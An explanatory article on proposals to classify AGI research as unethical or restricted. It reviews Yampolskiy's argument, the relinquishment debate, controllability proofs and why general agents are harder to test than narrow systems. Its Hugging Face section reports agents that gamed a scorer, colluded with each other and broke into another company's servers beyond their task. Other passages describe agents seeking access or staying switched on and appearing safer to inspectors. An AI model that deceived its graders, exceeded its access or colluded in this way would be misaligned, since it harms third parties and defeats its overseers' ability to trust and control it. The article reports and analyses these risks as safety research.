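# Classifying artificial general intelligence research as unethical or restricted

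## What does it mean to classify AGI research as unethical or restricted?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level or above across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Some computer scientists, campaigners and legislators put AGI research in the same class as human cloning or the development of biological weapons. They variously hold that researchers should refuse to do it, that they should do it only under supervision, or that the law should forbid it. Automating individual tasks would remain unrestricted. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took an early position of this kind in *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (2013). He accepted research that teaches a computer to sort mail or check spelling, but held that AGI research "should be considered unethical", mainly because a general problem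 solver able to improve itself could make humanity unnecessary and then extinct.

### The terms

Narrow AI is a system built to do one task or a small fixed set of tasks. A program that reads postcodes and sorts mail is narrow, and however accurate it becomes, it will not be able to check a contract. An AGI could prepare a tax return, learn an unfamiliar board game from its rulebook and then plan a chemistry experiment, without anyone rebuilding it between tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, a single ASI could design vaccines better than the best virologists and draft treaties better than the best lawyers.

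A system's breadth and its level of ability are separate dimensions. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Musser makes this point with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (systems that learn from text by predicting the next word), which were general though barely articulate.

Researchers disagree about how to tell when a machine has reached AGI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. They propose testing systems on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system above the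 median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores systems from 0% to 100% against the standard of "a well-educated adult". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

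People disagree about when "AGI research" succeeds. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models had already achieved AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first.

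Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI designs, trains and tests a better AI, which then does the same, with little or no human work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) explains that this process might be fast because each upgrade makes the system better at finding the next one, and that an "intelligence explosion" may follow if the pace keeps rising. Automated AI R&D is a broader term for any use of AI in the research and engineering that produce new AI, whether or not humans still direct it. Such use is already routine. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code being added to its codebase, though people kept a large advantage in choosing goals. The company said of full RSI, "We are not there yet".

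An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The definition excludes a war that kills a hundred million people if civilisation recovers, but it includes a world where people survive and can never again overrule the machines that run it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave another example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* retells, in which someone asks an AI agent to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the prime numbers, and the agent turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so.

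### Three strengths of classification

People who want AGI research "classified" may want any of three things, and the three differ a great deal in force.

The mildest classification is a moral judgement that researchers should not do AGI research. No official enforces it, and it works through conscience, refusals to take a job or join a project, and what colleagues think of those who carry on.

A restriction leaves the work lawful but attaches conditions, such as prior review, a licence or limits on funding. Yampolskiy wanted boards of AI experts, like those that review medical research, to read each proposal and decide whether it concerned a limited domain or might lead to a full AGI. A funding rule binds only those who need the funding, and private companies now build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) with investors' money. A research council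 could therefore reject every AGI proposal it received and hardly affect these companies, whereas a licensing law would affect them.

A prohibition is a law that forbids the work and punishes those who do it. Yampolskiy's chapter *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* describes an early proposal by Anthony Berglas to outlaw the production of more powerful processors so that a self-improving machine could never get the computing power it needed. Legislators have since drafted bills against superintelligence itself. Yampolskiy's own 2013 text covers all three strengths in a few paragraphs, going from "unethical" to review boards and then to "complete or partial bans", with a possible exception for research on safety and control.

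A person can judge AGI research unethical and still oppose a legal ban on it. The Hornet's *Special Edition*, a business newsletter, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 amid concerns over the race to self-improving superintelligence. Resigning does not require a law against the research. A researcher who left a laboratory because she thought the work was wrong could also, without contradicting herself, refuse to support a bill that punished it with prison terms. She might expect a national ban to hand the work to less careful developers abroad, or doubt that any court could define the offence.

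It is also possible to support restricting the research without judging it unethical. Anthropic continues to build frontier models, so it evidently does not accept that the work is wrong in present conditions, but it says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Someone can also think the danger is high without concluding that the research is wrong. In the week that Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the odds of human extinction within the decade above 10%, but he stayed at the company.

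### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model gets its abilities from training rather than from developers writing them by hand. Developers begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called its "weight". During training, developers show the network examples, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce the errors.

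The first long stage is pretraining, in which the network learns from billions or trillions of examples gathered from across the internet. A language model learns to predict the next word. Doing this well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so training on this one simple task can produce a model with many uses. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is largely unrefined.

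Developers then refine the base model through post-training. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward or penalty for each output and adjusts its weights to favour rewarded outputs. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer directly, so the model can train on a vast number of problems without human grading. Developers have used such training to produce "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for those steps.

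Finally, developers connect the model to other software. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run programs, plus code that lets it plan, act, check the result and try again. A chatbot that explains how to fix a program becomes an agent when it can open the files, make the change, run the tests and keep working on whatever fails.

"AGI research" could refer to several activities. It might mean the largest pretraining runs. Since January 2025, however, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so a classification that covered only pretraining would miss much of what now drives progress. The term might also cover distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation can be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly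 fine-tuned one of its models this way for about $10,000, not counting pretraining. But because it needs an existing teacher, distillation spreads advanced abilities without directly extending them. The word "research" is also ambiguous. Anthropic divides the building of a frontier model into research (deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results) and engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training), so a classification that used "research" in this narrow sense would leave out the training run itself.

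Today a firm that wants its letters sorted can give instructions to a general model, and a radiology tool and a programming agent can start from the same base model. Yampolskiy's contrast with mail sorting fits this situation less well, because it suggests two separate kinds of program, made by people with separate aims.

### What frontier models could do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it within a day. Mathematicians using AI had already settled hundreds of long-standing open problems since September.

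Agents had also become capable of long projects. One of Anthropic's engineers asked Claude Fable 5.2, the company's newest general-release model, for a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result boots and runs, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. GPT-6 Astra did well on unfamiliar tasks in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments where an agent has to work out the goal without instructions. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, so the test measures the whole system and not only the model.

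Results on paid work are more modest. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. According to the benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version, but still fell short on most projects. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a model able to prove the hardest theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

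Even so, statements about what AI cannot do have held up poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, listed carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. Both entries were out of date by the end of the year.

In 2013, Yampolskiy cited conjectures that a machine with human-level ability at every task would arrive in 20 to 200 years. Five years later, Everitt and colleagues still felt they had to explain why anyone should study the safety of AGI before knowing "whether it will ever exist", and the expert surveys they collected gave median dates for its arrival between 2040 and 2061. A ban passed in either year would have stopped very little, but one passed in December 2026 would affect identifiable companies with training runs in progress,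 and engineers who already use the current model for much of the work of building the next one.

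## What was the original argument?

Yampolskiy's case against AGI research takes up about a page of *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013), a chapter that mainly criticises "machine ethics", the attempt to program machines with a moral code. He wrote that no single code could satisfy everyone, because people disagree about ethics, and that a machine that behaved as well as a human would still sometimes behave immorally. He wanted engineers to build machines that were safe by design. The hardest problem he set them was to find a safety mechanism that would still work after a machine had redesigned itself thousands of times, when a single bug could undo every guarantee. The section "AGI Research Is Unethical" comes straight after that problem. He had presented an early version at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and his May 2013 post repeats the argument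 almost word for word.

### The comparison with cloning and weapons

Yampolskiy starts from research that society already limits. Laws ban or restrict human cloning, certain medical and psychological experiments on people, and research on great apes, because of what the work may do to its subjects. Moratoriums cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because of what they could do to humanity. Either reason can apply without the other. For example, a cloning experiment could wrong the child it produced without endangering anyone else. Yampolskiy argues that both reasons apply to AGI research, because an AGI might be conscious and able to suffer, and because AGI could lead to human extinction.

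Yampolskiy calls teaching a computer to sort mail or check spelling "certainly ethical" and says it poses no existential risk. He doesn't argue for this, but a mail sorter cannot design its successor or compete with people at other tasks. The chapter ends with an 1863 letter in which the novelist Samuel Butler called for the destruction of every machine. Yampolskiy admired the letter as a prediction, but his proposal would allow nearly all the machines of his day.

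Yampolskiy gives one sentence to the argument that experiments could make an AGI suffer, and he undercuts it in the next section of the same chapter. Arguing there against rights for robots, he writes that machines can't feel pain, or at least that engineers can design them not to feel anything, so their owners may destroy them as needed. If machines can't feel pain, experiments can't hurt an AGI. Under the weaker claim, the suffering argument applies only to AGIs that aren't designed this way. His case therefore rests mostly on the risk of extinction.

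### The extinction argument, premise by premise

Yampolskiy says that his conclusion "follows logically" from a few observations. In order, the steps are these:

1. A true AGI would be able to solve any kind of problem and to improve itself recursively.
2. It could therefore outcompete humans in any domain.
3. Humans would then be unnecessary, and so subject to extinction.
4. Research that could lead to this belongs among the dangerous technologies, alongside chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
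5. Society restricts dangerous technologies, so it should restrict AGI research too, and regard it as unethical.

The first premise depends partly on how AGI is defined. A system that matched an average adult at most tasks would count as an AGI under several current definitions, but it would not outcompete a good surgeon or lawyer. The argument relies on self-improvement to get from such a system to the second premise.

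The third premise has the largest gap, because being unnecessary does not entail going extinct. A bus company no longer needs a retired driver, but it has no reason to harm her. For extinction to follow, the machines would have to aim to eliminate people or to acquire something people need to live.

Yampolskiy and a co-author, Joshua Fox, expanded the conference paper into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which the journal *Topoi* published in August 2012. There they supplied the missing premise, arguing that an intelligent agent will use every resource it can get to pursue its goals, unless those goals rule this out. People need matter and energy to survive. A machine far more powerful than humans, with goals that left out human welfare, would take that matter and energy for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect. This repairs the argument, but its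 supporters must now show more than that the machine would be better than humans at everything. They must also show that it would have open-ended goals that leave people out, and that its makers would fail to notice or correct this.

The 2013 post describes another way a machine might do harm. If its makers ordered a superintelligence to make all people happy, it might give everyone a daily cocktail of drugs, or lobotomise them, or notice that happy people smile and have surgeons fix a permanent smile on every face. Yampolskiy uses the term "Singularity Paradox" for the fear that superintelligent machines will be too stupid to have common sense. The example is now a poor guide to what machines fail to understand, since an ordinary chatbot can explain why nobody who gave that order would want a lobotomy. But Yampolskiy and Fox had already pointed out that being able to predict people's answers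 to moral questions would not give a machine any motive to act on them.

Yampolskiy also doesn't estimate how likely the danger is. He writes that an AGI has the "potential" to outcompete people and that people are "subject to" extinction, but this would be true whether the chance were one in ten or one in a billion. Readers therefore have no estimate of the danger to weigh against the medicines or wealth that AGI might bring. The chapter closes by advising readers to assume that AGI may present serious risks and "to proceed or not to proceed accordingly", which is consistent with almost any policy.

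The last step of the argument goes from "restricted" to "unethical" without enough support. Governments restrict many activities that few people consider wrong in themselves, such as flying an aircraft or selling fireworks. If AGI research resembles work on dangerous technologies, that is a reason to regulate it, but it doesn't show that the researchers are acting wrongly. The comparison with weapons can't show this either, because weapons designers intend their products to do damage and AGI researchers generally don't.

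### Handing over decisions

Yampolskiy describes a second route to disaster, in which people may give machines power voluntarily because the machines are more capable and make fewer errors. He quotes at length from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. In Kaczynski's account, as society grows more complicated and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity should not put its future in the hands of machines, because it could not take the power back.

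This story avoids the gap in the extinction argument. It requires no hostile machine, contest over resources or self-improvement, and it ends in a permanent loss of control, which counts as an existential risk even if everyone survives. But it fits Yampolskiy's classification poorly, because dependence could grow through many separate narrow systems, such as one that balances the electricity grid, another that sets interest rates and another that decides who gets a hospital bed. Yampolskiy's rules would allow all of them.

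Yampolskiy and Fox quote the same passage to reject it. They write that the risk from superintelligence is "extinction, not domination". They argue that the wish to dominate evolved in humans and other animals, and that a superintelligence would have no use for human subjects. One with the wrong goals would use up what people need to live, while one with the right goals would serve human interests, including freedom. They add that people already depend on modern farming and public health without fearing them. The comparison with farming is fair, but it holds only if the machine's goals are right, which is in doubt. They also misread Kaczynski slightly when they accuse him of assuming that machines will seek to dominate, since the passage explicitly denies that machines would seize power.

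### The review boards

Yampolskiy's boards of experts would sort research proposals, and limited-domain projects would go ahead. Projects that might lead to *uncontrolled* AGI would lose their funding or be banned, though safety work might be exempt.

Yampolskiy uses the word "uncontrolled" only at this stage. A few lines earlier he condemned AGI research as such, so it is unclear whether a board could approve an AGI whose makers had shown that they could control it. In his article with Fox, the answer is yes. They call AGI research unethical when it is done "without careful safety design in advance", and say humanity can look forward to the benefits of a superintelligence with the right goals. They propose a graded response, from supervision through limits on funding to a partial or complete ban, and would encourage safety research only where its risks were in proportion to its benefits.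 Yampolskiy had already published this qualified version when he wrote the unqualified one in his post of May 2013.

A board of this kind has to judge a proposal by where it might lead, which its members may have no way to know. Today's general-purpose models grew out of training neural networks to predict the next word in a text. A board that received a plan for such training in 2013 would have had good reason to group it with spellchecking, as one task in one domain.

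Yampolskiy and Fox cite two precedents as evidence that scientists will accept such limits. The first is the institutional review boards that have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences since the 1970s, which regulate experimenters despite having little formal power. The second is the set of rules that biologists drew up at the 1975 Asilomar conference for experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). Scientists have largely followed these rules despite the temptation to get ahead by breaking them. Both precedents are encouraging for universities, but they are weaker evidence about the private companies that now lead the field.

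In *Unethical Research*, a paper on how someone might build a malevolent AI, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) expected an oversight board to severely limit AGI work or at least slow it down, but thought it very unlikely that a board would prevent an uncontrolled AGI altogether. A delay is valuable mainly if someone uses the time to make AGI safer, so the proposal depends heavily on the exemption for safety research.

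### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a much better-known computer scientist, had asked for a wider prohibition. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) named three technologies as too dangerous to pursue freely: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, which for him included robots more intelligent than people. All three could produce things that copy themselves, and he wrote that one robot could therefore become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. They also required no rare materials or large factories, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause destruction on a scale that only states had managed before.

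Joy rejected colonising space because it would leave most people behind, and defensive shields because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. That left "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of these technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time, because companies were developing the technologies for profit and inspectors would have to see their secrets. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

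Yampolskiy took a good deal from this essay and quotes its closing words. Joy had also used the Kaczynski passage, which he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that revealed the author's name only on the next page. But Joy's essay also includes a mechanism for extinction and estimates of the risk, both of which Yampolskiy's chapter lacks. The mechanism comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes. In a free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, though Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots. The estimates were guesses, but specific enough for a critic to dispute. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving.

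Kurzweil (2000) answered that October in *Promise and Peril*, agreeing that the dangers were real but objecting that the remedy was too broad. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of engineering, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. Giving up a whole field would also mean giving up its treatments for cancer and other diseases, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build a device able to copy itself in the natural environment, or could make every device get its copying instructions from a secure central server.

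The philosopher Max More was more hostile to relinquishment, which he called both unworkable and "ethically appalling" in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), his reply for Extropy Institute, an organisation that promoted human enhancement. Six billion people would never agree to it, he wrote, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If the responsible countries alone gave up the technologies, they would disarm themselves while others did not. Meanwhile, billions would go on dying of diseases that the technologies might cure. More conceded that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it greatly reduced the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice, but he thought it had almost no chance of success and would require an enormous sacrifice. The disagreement was also partly about values, since he added that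 even better odds of survival would not necessarily justify giving up the free search for knowledge.

Yampolskiy's proposal is much closer to Kurzweil's position than to Joy's. He would give up AGI but keep other AI, and he proposes no limits on genetics or nanotechnology. Whether the proposal is fine-grained enough depends on whether anyone can separate AGI from the AI people want to keep. The other objection, that restrictions would bind careful developers and leave the work to careless ones, applies to Yampolskiy as much as to Joy, and he does not answer it in the chapter.

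### From safety engineering to uncontrollability

In 2012 and 2013 Yampolskiy asked engineers to solve the safety problem, but by 2020 he had decided that it had no solution. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asked how humanity could remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He distinguished four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and stops at the gym because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

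His proof covers the two extremes, explicit and delegated control. If someone gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, so no response counts as obedience and explicit control can't be complete. Under delegated control the AI makes the decisions, so humans are not in control at all. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between these two, each giving up some safety for some control and guaranteeing neither. He supports the proof with limits established in other fields, such as the finding that no general procedure can verify that an agent will keep to a set of rules. He also gives a new reason for the old contrast with mail sorting. A narrow system has a finite number of choices, so engineers could in principle correct every possible mistake, whereas an AGI can go wrong in infinitely many ways.

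The paper supplies the probability that was missing in 2013. It says that without an effective safety programme, the world faces "an almost guaranteed event" that could cause an existential catastrophe. It argues that the first AGI will be in effect a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build, and that safe designs are a tiny minority. But developers do not draw at random, because they test their systems and train them towards behaviour that people prefer. If this works badly, the danger may still be great, but the number of possible unsafe designs does not show how badly it works.

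At this stage his recommendations were milder than his conclusion. He wanted more money for safety research, which could make AI safer even if never perfectly safe, and said that moratoriums and partial bans "should be considered". By 2024 he had gone further, warning that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it, according to Taylor & Francis' *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's notice for his book on the subject. He has since compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison overstates his case, because the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, while no known law of nature rules out a safe machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks one of his interviews into premises, includes the claim that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred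 years or more.

The main objection is that he has proved much less than he concludes. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems, notes that the "Disobey!" proof covers only explicit control and applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans. A sergeant who ordered a recruit to "Disobey me!" would create the same paradox, yet armies still control their soldiers well enough. The survey leaves implicit, aligned and delegated control as open questions.

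A similar objection applies to Yampolskiy's use of the theory of computation. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers Alfonseca and colleagues, whose work Yampolskiy cites. They had argued that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe, because no test can tell whether every possible program is safe. The reply points out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers only need to write one program whose behaviour they can predict, so they can do without a test that works on all programs. The example shows that the lack of a universal test does not rule out a safe superintelligence, but it does not help anyone build one, and a system able to run any program would be far harder to predict than one that prints a sentence.

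Yampolskiy's best reply is that existential risk allows no second attempt, so a partly safe superintelligence is not safe enough. Mathematics can't establish that claim, because it is about how much risk people should accept. Joy recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would destroy the world, and they went ahead with the test. A rule requiring certainty would have stopped them, though one that set a low limit on risk might not have. The choice of rule also determines a review board's purpose. If a board must have proof of perfect control and Yampolskiy is right that none can exist, it would have to reject every AGI proposal, including one with the careful safety design that he and Fox asked for.

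## Why would general problem solving be more dangerous than narrow automation?

Yampolskiy's classification assumes that a machine able to solve any kind of problem is more dangerous than one that does a single job, however well. His example of mail sorting is a good way to test that assumption, by comparing two machines in the same sorting office. The first is a mail sorter that photographs each envelope, reads the address and drops the letter into one of 20 bins. The second is a general AI agent with a computer, an email account and an instruction to get the mail sorted.

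### The sorter and the agent

The sorter has 20 possible outputs. An engineer can't test it on every possible envelope, but she can list everything it could do, and the worst outcome is that a letter goes to the wrong town. She can then run 100,000 letters through the machine and count the mistakes. Next month's post will look much like last month's, so the count is a good guide to how the sorter will perform.

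Suppose the agent also has 20 options at each step, such as opening a file, running a program or sending an email, and works for 50 steps. There are 20^50 possible sequences, or about 10^65. A computer that had checked a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in 10^38 of them.

The size of that number doesn't make the agent dangerous. A sorter that handles 50 letters can also produce 20^50 sequences of outputs, but nobody needs to test them all, because where one letter lands has no effect on the next. With the agent, earlier steps can change the effect of later ones. Deleting a file is harmless if the agent has already copied it and may be disastrous if it hasn't, so the engineer would have to test whole sequences as well as single actions.

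The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that a chess program generally does nothing except play chess. Its moves affect one another and nobody can test every game, so its results are unpredictable, but its scope (the areas it works in) and its behaviour (the sorts of things it does there) are predictable. With a general system, all three can be unpredictable. A general agent is therefore hard to test because its steps build on one another and nobody has fixed its scope.

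Engineers can still test a sample. If a company ran the agent a million times without a disaster, a standard statistical rule would put the chance of disaster below about three in a million per run, with 95% confidence. At ten million runs a day, that would still allow up to 30 disasters a day. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a general system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2014 essay that people will keep finding new settings in which to use such a system, so its makers can't write a complete specification or build a test environment that represents them all. Unlike a mail sorter, a system that models its inspectors might also choose actions that make it look safer than it is, a problem the essay raised.

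The agent also chooses its own means. The sorter's makers decided how it would sort, but the agent's user specifies only the result. The agent might write a program to read the addresses, as the user intended, or it might return every difficult letter marked "address unknown", which would also leave no unsorted mail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem goal misspecification and compares it to a person obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. More careful instructions help only up to a point, because nobody can list every unacceptable method in advance. The paper also describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but not afterwards. For example, an agent that had learned to empty the in-tray would pass every test in an office where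 delivering the letters was the only way to empty it.

General skills also carry over to tasks that their developers never intended. An agent that can write a program to read addresses may also be able to find a weakness in the postal service's customer database. Aguirre cites GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, which developed many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

Finally, some intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal. Getting more computing power, getting more passwords and staying switched on would all help an agent sort mail or trade shares. Yampolskiy and Fox used this reasoning to explain why a machine with no ill will might take what people need, and Bengio and colleagues think such subgoals are likely to emerge whatever the original goal. The sorter can't pursue them, because none of its 20 outputs would get it any of these things. Even agents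 only tend to pursue them. An agent limited to 50 steps and a small backlog of letters has little to gain from acquiring a data centre, and good training might teach it to use only the access its user had given it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

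The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 eventually used the main message board. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the research paper on the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and disqualify them, so they began trying to fool the scorer. They split this work into projects, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects, and about 700 agents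 took part. OpenAI hadn't switched on any check of the agents' records, and they could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

OpenAI first reported that the agents had gone to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The later investigation found that most were more interested in the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited getting access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, 66 cited shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 cited helping other agents. An AI model extracted these motives from the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

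Much of this fits the argument about the sorting office. OpenAI specified a result, and the agents chose a route to it through another company's servers. Two-thirds of the sample sought access that would be useful for many purposes. The agents' general abilities also mattered, because a program that could only exploit software flaws would not have read a research paper, formed a theory about how its work would be marked and recruited others to test it. The incident is weaker evidence that dangerous skills develop unintentionally, because OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking, and one of its researchers noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances.

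The incident provides much less evidence about human extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no motive to harm people. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from humans. A few showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But most carried on, even when they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and they did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

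Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, reached a more alarming conclusion, writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). She may be right about the pace of change, but in a takeover the agents would have to keep what they had seized while people tried to take it back, and Hugging Face shut these agents out on 13 July. However, OpenAI reports that agents broke further into its own systems over the following days.

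### Autonomy, scope and agency

The agents in July ran for days without anyone approving what they did, so some of the danger came from their independence and not from the breadth of their skills. Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (acting independently), generality (covering many tasks) and intelligence (doing them well), and he thinks the gravest danger arises when all three are high. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic. For example, a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is narrow and not very capable. A small language model is general, but it is weak and waits for instructions. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else. Aguirre thinks that systems with two of the properties need much more care. He would keep building "Tool AI", which stays under human control. He compares such a tool to a chainsaw,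 which can injure its user but doesn't act on its own, and a full AGI to a pet tiger.

Under Aguirre's criterion, the sorting office could use a general model to plan how to handle the Christmas post and have the manager carry out the plan. Yampolskiy's contrast offers less guidance about such a model, which does many tasks but takes no action. But Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. The manager might need only a short program to connect the planner to the office's computers, and earlier tests of the planner would not have covered the combined system.

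Timnit Gebru, who founded the AI research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to AGI on grounds that would apply even if it never became superhuman. In the abstract of their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that standard engineering principles work for systems with specific applications, but that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". An engineer can test a lift because she knows how much weight it should carry and how many floors it should serve, but she can't write an equivalent specification for a machine meant to do whatever anyone asks. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined, well-scoped systems instead. Much of their paper makes a separate charge, that the ambition to build AGI descends from the twentieth-century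 eugenics movement, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on it.

MIRI had started from a similar premise ten years earlier but reached a different conclusion. Because a general system would be so hard to test, it wanted researchers to start working on AGI safety early, using mathematical models and proofs as well as tests. For example, engineers might prove that a person can always shut a program down, even though they could never test every situation where someone might need to. MIRI warned that such proofs rest on assumptions that may be wrong, so they can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

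People are general problem solvers too, and employers don't test a new postal worker in every situation she might meet. They rely on references, limited access, the threat of dismissal and knowing roughly how people behave. MIRI argued that this knowledge of people would mislead them about a machine that has similar abilities but works differently. Misjudging a machine could also do more harm than misjudging one postal worker, because a developer may be running a thousand copies of the same agent.

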